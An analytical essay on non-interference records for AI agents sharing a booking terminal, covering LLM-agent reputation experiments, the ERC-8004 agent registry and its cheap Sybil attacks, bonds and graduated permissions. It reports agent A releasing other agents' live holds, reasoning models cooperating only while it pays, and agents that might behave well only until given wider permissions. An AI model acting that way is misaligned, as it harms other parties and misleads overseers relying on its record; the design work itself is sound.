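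The terminal can turn away any agent without a registered owner, but an open network may have no way to do so. For such cases, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed a corporation that people own and AI runs. It could hold property and go to court in its own name. Hu and colleagues object that this rearranges liability without making the agent itself accountable. That may not matter to B, as long as somebody with an interest in its hold can prevent the next release.

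An owner's reputation can be sold too. In Mailath and Samuelson's work on markets for brand names, competent newcomers buy average reputations and try to improve them, while inept ones buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then damage. The managers should therefore treat the sale of a haulage company much as they treat a software update. If an entry names both the owner and the exact version of the agent, the managers can use the version to help predict the next breach and can make the owner pay for it.

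### Experiments with language-model agents

Two groups have tested whether reputation changes how language-model agents behave. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system called RepuNet, in which agents rate themselves and one another after each encounter, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The instructions described some agents as self-interested and others as cooperative. The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents of each type. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme. In the third, one agent promised to share the proceeds of an investment and could then break that promise. The table gives the average rate of cooperation, participation or successful investment at the end of five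 runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The effect is large, and it also appeared with two other models in the prisoner's dilemma. Without ratings or gossip, cooperation in that game fell to 9 per cent, even though half the agents were instructed to be cooperative.

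But gossip added only two to four percentage points to ratings, so most of the improvement in RepuNet seems to have come from the agents' own trust in those they had met rather than from shared reputation. The agents could also cut off partners they disliked, which B cannot do at the terminal.

About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a preference for praise, but 85 per cent of agents took part, so there was more to praise than to criticise. If agents do prefer to report good behaviour, their gossip would make a poor record of non-interference, because rare bad events are the most informative part of such a record.

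Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed trust from the experiment. In the main test of their system, ALIGN, no two agents ever met twice. One agent could pay 1 to give another 5, and in the next round it would be on the receiving end with a new partner. The recipient then posted a message about the donor that everyone could read. All the agents had instructions to pursue their own long-term gain. In theory, self-interested agents can sustain this kind of help when:

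γ ≥ c/b

Here c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the recipient, and γ is now the weight an agent gives each round relative to the one before. The threshold is therefore 1/5, or 0.2. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, and four of them show the range of results. The table gives the share of occasions on which agents helped.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
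|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models behaved much as the theory predicts, helping when a good reputation benefited them and stopping almost entirely when it didn't. This counts against the view that reputation can influence only beings that feel its loss, since these agents needed only the public messages and the terms of the game. Names and configurations stayed fixed throughout, though, so the experiment doesn't address the rest of the argument by Hu and colleagues, who make the same criticism of RepuNet.

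A good record would mean different things for different models in the table. GPT-4o Mini went on helping when it no longer benefited from doing so, so its record is some evidence of its habits. A record of 100 per cent for DeepSeek's model is better evidence of the incentives it faced, and would not reliably predict its conduct once those incentives changed. When the agents knew in advance which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. An agent whose owner plans to retire it on a set date is in the same position, which is another reason to keep a record for the owner. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and if better reasoning makes agents more responsive to incentives, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, the records of newer models may depend even more on the conditions in which they earned them.

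Neither experiment measured non-interference directly. An agent that "defects" in ALIGN keeps its own money and leaves the other agent no worse off, so the test measured helpfulness. Defecting in RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma hurts the partner, but the partner had no prior claim to cooperation. The investment scenario comes closest because the agent that kept the money broke a promise, but it had promised to deliver something, not to leave something alone.

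Researchers could easily build a more direct test from the conflicts that Xie and colleagues collected. They could tell half the agents that a log of their actions would follow them, or their owners, to the next job, and tell the other half nothing. They should also vary the value of the contested resource, because a record should work best when little is at stake. And they should include some resources that the agent is entitled to take, to see whether fear of damaging its record makes it leave those alone too.

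## Sharing the record among strangers, and what to require besides it

A record can discourage A from releasing holds only if somebody writes in it and others can read it. Suppose A's owner wants to use a second terminal, where nobody has seen the first terminal's log. The managers there look A up on a public review site where customers leave ratings. A's only customer is the company that owns it, which wanted 500 slots, got 490 and gives A five stars. B lost a slot to A, but it can't rate A because it never bought anything from A.

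The site also has no entry for the 31 occasions when A found a live hold and left it alone. The companies that owned those holds never learned that A had wanted their slots. If B manages to post a complaint, readers will see the breach but can't tell whether A has met forty live holds or forty thousand.

Some review sites accept ratings only from people who can prove a purchase, because that makes fake reviews more expensive. For interference, this rule excludes the main witness. B has no receipt, but the calendar shows that B placed a hold and that A released it before it expired. To keep out fake complaints, a site could ask for proof of a claim, such as B's hold, instead of proof of purchase. Records of clean exposures will have to come from the terminal's log or from staged tests, since no company has a reason to report that its hold survived.

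### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard intended to give AI agents a record that strangers can share. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can alter old entries. The standard has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its three registries and report how people have used them.

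In Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard, the identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that lists the agent's services. An owner can transfer the number to someone else, and the agent's feedback goes with it. The reputation registry accepts feedback as a number, with up to two tags for what the number measures and an optional link to evidence. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the original entry stays visible. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Under an earlier version of the standard, only the agent's owner or operator could request a check, and A's owner has little reason to request one on B's behalf. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry running on any of the main networks they studied.

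Under the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), B could not have given feedback on A, because each agent authorised a client to give feedback when it accepted that client's task, and A never accepted a task from B. Now anyone with an Ethereum account may submit feedback except the agent's owner and approved operators, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026). B can therefore complain without providing proof, but so can a competitor of A's with a thousand new accounts.

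Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
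| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing suspect reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain fewer than one agent in twenty had any feedback. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found much the same on Ethereum four weeks later, and found that agents rarely rate one another. Most of what agents do happens outside the blockchain, so the feedback may show only part of how they deal with each other.

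Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. An exchange paying many unrelated customers could create the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine. But in the largest groups, the reviewers also rated long lists of agents one after another, reusing the same scores and tags, which looks automated. Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack.

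### The price of a false report

The costs in the table are so low because one extra top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average past 90. An agent with more feedback takes more work. Suppose the terminal enters 100 for each live hold that A left alone and 0 for each one it released, which gives A an average of 77.5 over 40 entries. To reach 90, A's owner would need:

fake top ratings = 40 × (90 − 77.5)/(100 − 90) = 50

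At the median fee on Base, 50 ratings cost about 14 cents. That assumes the reader ignores ratings above 100, which the registry accepts, along with very large negative ones. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

False accusations achieve even more for their cost against a reader who weighs evidence sensibly but doesn't check it. In the earlier example of careful and careless agents, one breach outweighed 463 clean exposures. On Base, inventing that breach would cost about a quarter of a cent, while inventing enough clean exposures to cancel it would cost $1.25. So far there has been little to gain from either. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it.

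They recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, so that one extreme rating can't dominate. This is sound advice for opinions about quality, but it would hide breaches in a non-interference record. A's 40 entries include 31 scores of 100, so its median is 100, the same as for an agent that has never touched another agent's hold. Trimming the lowest quarter of the entries would also remove all nine breaches. They also recommend that each piece of feedback refer to a payment or a task that others can verify, which would exclude B again unless the standard also accepted proof of a claim.

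### Where interference could go

ERC-8004 has no field meant for recording interference. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's example tags, which all describe the agent's own service: quality ratings, whether the service is reachable and who owns it, uptime, success rate, response time, the freshness of blockchain data, revenue and trading returns. However, reviewers can invent tags, and Quicknode lists "safety" among the common ones. The terminal could therefore tag an entry "live hold released" and link it to the full account of what happened to B.

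The registry could also record clean exposures. Under SATI, trusted organisations called watchtowers would test agents regularly and publish the results. The terminal could act as a watchtower by posting A's totals each quarter, 40 exposures and 9 breaches. Anyone who consulted the registry could then read only the entries from the terminal's account, so a thousand fake reviewers would make no difference. But the reader would have to trust the terminal, and the blockchain would do little more than stop the terminal from quietly rewriting an old entry.

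Publishing also reveals information about B's business to competitors, such as when its vaccine lorry was due. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) raises this problem with ERC-8004's permanent public record and proposes cryptographic credentials that let an agent prove a claim, such as an audit score, without exposing the dealings behind it. More simply, the terminal can publish only totals and keep the individual entries for anyone with a stake in a dispute.

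One proposal comes closer to what B needs. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8004*, Sumeet Chougule suggested a function for reporting incidents, with codes for an unresponsive agent, malformed data, a broken rule and malicious behaviour. The reporter would put down a small deposit and would not need to be a customer. If the accused agent didn't respond within a set period, the report would stand and the reporter would get the deposit back. If the agent matched the deposit, the case would go to arbitration and the winner would take both deposits.

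When the other side contests a report, a reporter with a chance q of winning gains, on average, (2q − 1) times the deposit. B has the calendar log as evidence, so it should nearly always win. But a tenant whose building has lost its stored warmth, and who is only 40 per cent sure which agent used it, would lose a fifth of the deposit on average and may decide not to report the loss. An innocent agent could also have a breach recorded against it because its owner was on holiday and missed the deadline. The function would also count incidents without counting how often each agent was in a position to interfere.

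### Three other designs

AgentReputation, the system of separate cards for separate kinds of work, grades evidence in a useful way. Chishti and colleagues give every entry a strength, so that an expert's review counts for more than an automated test, and a test counts for more than a scan of the agent's code. Another field records later disputes, reversals and penalties. Each entry starts from a commissioned task, so the harm to B could be recorded only as a later dispute about A's booking. The terminal could still borrow the grading, with an unsupported complaint at the bottom, a log entry above it, and a log entry that agrees with the yard camera at the top.

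*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a shared memory where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings run from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and can include a separate score for safety. An agent that nobody has rated gets 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so a reader can distinguish an unknown agent from a mediocre one. Any record of non-interference should make the same distinction.

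Cairn also halves a rating's weight every three days. This suits tools that change often, but a breach would lose 99 per cent of its weight in 20 days. A meets about 40 live holds a quarter, so its score would rest on the equivalent of about two of them at any time. One report of harm moves a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46, which protects agents from slander but means a real breach also barely lowers the score.

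Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with dishonest agents. When agents picked partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. The F1 score combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were right. When agents refused to deal with anyone who had a low score, F1 fell to 0.07 because nobody collected further evidence about the suspects. Interference records have an advantage here because B keeps meeting A whether it wants to or not, but they lose it if the managers suspend A.

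The simulations also showed that false accusations did little damage while honest raters were in the majority, but quite suddenly overwhelmed the system once they were not. In the ERC-8004 data, suspect reviewers had written 41 per cent of the feedback on Ethereum, 96 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 93 per cent on Base. If most of those reviewers are fake, pooling opinions would already fail on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

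Bad reports may be hard to find even when they are genuine. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn for tasks that agents had recorded and checked whether the tool or data source used for each task appeared in the first five results. Tools and sources with mostly bad ratings appeared 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others. A manager who searches for booking agents and finds no complaints about A should therefore look up A by name as well.

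In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that agents carry signed credentials. After checking a job, the client signs a statement that the agent completed a particular task on a given date and to a given specification. The agent collects these statements, and a new client can look for those that match its needs. This avoids a single score and makes forgery difficult, but a client who signs for finished work knows nothing of B. Tomašev and colleagues do suggest adding scores for how an agent worked, including whether it followed safety rules, and warn that agents could improve their records by taking only easy jobs.

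The terminal could sign its own credential stating that A met 40 live holds in the quarter and released 9. A's owner would be tempted to show the second terminal only A's good quarters, so the managers should number the credentials to make any gap obvious.

### Protection while the record is short

None of these designs helps much with an agent that connected an hour ago. The terminal has several ways to protect B before there is any record to read.

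B could require A to have a certificate. Durfee and Singh thought that certification might help outsiders who can't see how an agent makes its decisions. An inspector could check that A reads a hold's expiry time, compares it with a reliable clock and asks the hold's owner before releasing anything. This would assure B that A's procedure was careful on the day of the inspection. But A's owner pays for the certificate, which gives inspectors a commercial reason to be lenient. The certificate also no longer covers the agent in use once the owner installs a different version. Tomašev and colleagues describe a partial remedy, secure hardware that can prove to outsiders that the agent is running unmodified code.

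The inspector also has to check whether the agent interferes with others. A related Ethereum standard combines five kinds of check on an agent's security into a risk score from 0 to 100, but A could be perfectly secure against attackers and still keep releasing other companies' holds.

A second option is a bond, money that the agent's owner deposits and loses if the agent commits a breach. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which a job counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching sum. A panel settles the dispute if software can't. AgentBond, which one of its developers describes in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, pays the forfeited money to the client. Both protect the party that hired the agent, but at the terminal, the bond would have to be payable to any company whose hold the agent released.

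The size of a bond depends on whether it is meant to deter interference or compensate for it. A penalty of 20 would deter A from taking an ordinary slot, but it would leave B 1,980 short if the lost slot cost it 2,000. A bond of 2,000 would cover one such loss, but every honest owner would have to lock up the same amount, which is easy for a company with 500 lorries and hard for one with a single lorry. If the managers also required a matching sum from anyone who challenged an agent, B would have to find 2,000 on the day it lost a delivery. B would get nothing if it noticed the interference after the deadline for challenges.

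A penalty can stay on an agent's record even when the money is gone. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains, keeps a penalty on the record after the owner unlinks the registration where the agent incurred it. An owner who starts again with an unconnected identity would still escape the penalty.

#### Capping the damage

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits what clients can lose to fake identities, without first working out which identities are fake. It is designed for markets where AI agents pay one another. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust with enough spare capacity connects the payer to the payee. The payment ties up that capacity, which is released if the payer is satisfied or neutral and permanently lost otherwise.

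Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 10, connect honest agents to a swindler. The swindler can create thousands of identities and have them vouch for one another for any amount, but every payment from an honest agent has to cross one of those two links. The honest agents can therefore lose at most 20. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

Swindlers can also attack as buyers, by paying honest agents and then complaining to use up the trust between them. Zhang and colleagues limit this by letting buyers' complaints use up trust only in proportion to what those buyers have paid honest sellers, and by capping each chain at H links. Each unit the attackers pay can then destroy at most H − 1 units of trust between honest agents.

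Authorising an ordinary payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, and new sellers pay a fee to get their first link. AgentValve also has to start from a few agents that everyone accepts as honest, and its guarantee fails if they turn out to be dishonest. Its main limitation is that it protects only payers. B pays A nothing, so under AgentValve A could strand B's lorry without using up any capacity.

The terminal could still set a limit but apply it to each haulage company, for example by allowing a company two releases of other agents' holds per day, however many agents it registers. With a loss of 2,000 per release, one company could then do at most 4,000 of damage in a day. A release would count against the allowance until the calendar showed, or the hold's owner confirmed, that the hold was dead. Careful companies might also run out of releases on a morning with several breakdowns and leave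 a bay empty.

#### Widening permissions with evidence

The managers could also start a new agent with few permissions and add more as its reputation improves, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. Agents with little reputation get spending caps and compulsory supervision, while those with a good one work with little intervention. For serious actions, an agent would get permission only for the current task, and a person would have to approve it first where appropriate. The system would automatically cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly dropped.

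At the terminal, a new agent could release only its own holds. After a successful trial, it could ask a manager to release another agent's hold when the calendar showed a breakdown report. Later it could release such a hold without asking, if the hold's owner had ten minutes to object. These limits protect B better than a bond does, because they prevent most of the harm and work even if B notices nothing. The burden falls largely on newcomers, who work more slowly until they qualify, but managers also have to deal with the requests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests eventually approve them without looking.

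Strict permissions also produce little evidence of restraint, so the managers need to test the agent with staged holds in a copy of the calendar where it can release them. An agent might behave well only until it gets wider permissions, which is a reason to keep the limit of two releases a day even for trusted agents.

If the terminal cancelled D's permissions automatically based on an open registry like ERC-8004, a competitor could lock D out of the calendar by filing a false report for less than a cent. Only a breach in the terminal's own log should trigger cancellation, and the managers should be able to restore D's permissions within minutes.

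The terminal can avoid much of this trouble by having the calendar itself deal with crashed programs. The calendar would contact a hold's owner and release the hold after ten minutes without an answer, so no other agent would need to be able to release it. The record would then matter for things that software can't easily lock, such as the power socket between the two bays.

### A two-part record for the terminal

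A's record might look like this after the quarter in which it took B's slot. The counts of bookings and live holds come from the original story, and the other figures are illustrative.

| | Capability record | Non-interference record |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and version | A's haulage company, version 3.1 all quarter | The same |
| What the managers count | Attempts to book a slot | Exposures, when A wanted a slot on which another agent had a live hold |
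| Total | 500 | 40 |
| Good outcomes | 490 slots booked | 31 holds left alone |
| Rate, with 95 per cent margin | 98%, give or take 1.2 points | 77.5%, give or take 12.9 points |
| Urgent slots only | 57 booked out of 60 | 3 holds left alone out of 6 |
| Staged tests, not in the total | None | 15 holds left alone out of 20 |
| Source | Calendar log | Calendar log; monitoring caught 40 of 50 test releases |
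| Unconfirmed complaints, not in the total | None | 2 |
| Effect on other companies | Not applicable | 9 lorries delayed, by 27 hours in all |
| Did A tell the hold's owner at once? | Not applicable | In 1 case out of 9 |
| Permissions during the quarter | Could book any free slot | Could release any agent's hold |
| Bond | None | None |

The managers sign the record and give it a number. After reading it, the managers of the second terminal might well let A book slots, since A is good at that, but refuse it any power over other agents' holds.

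Before relying on a record like this, a reader should ask:

- Could the companies that the agent harmed file a report without being its customers or needing its permission?
- How many exposures stand beside the breaches, and did any involve stakes as high as the reader's own?
- Was the agent able to interfere on those occasions, or did the software prevent it?
- Which rule did each breach violate, and could the agent see the other party's claim?
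- Who counted, and what would it have cost to add a false entry?
- What share of breaches would the monitoring have caught?
- Does the agent still have the same owner, version and tools?
- Are any periods missing?
- If the agent interferes tomorrow, what limits the damage, and how much of the loss will anyone repay?
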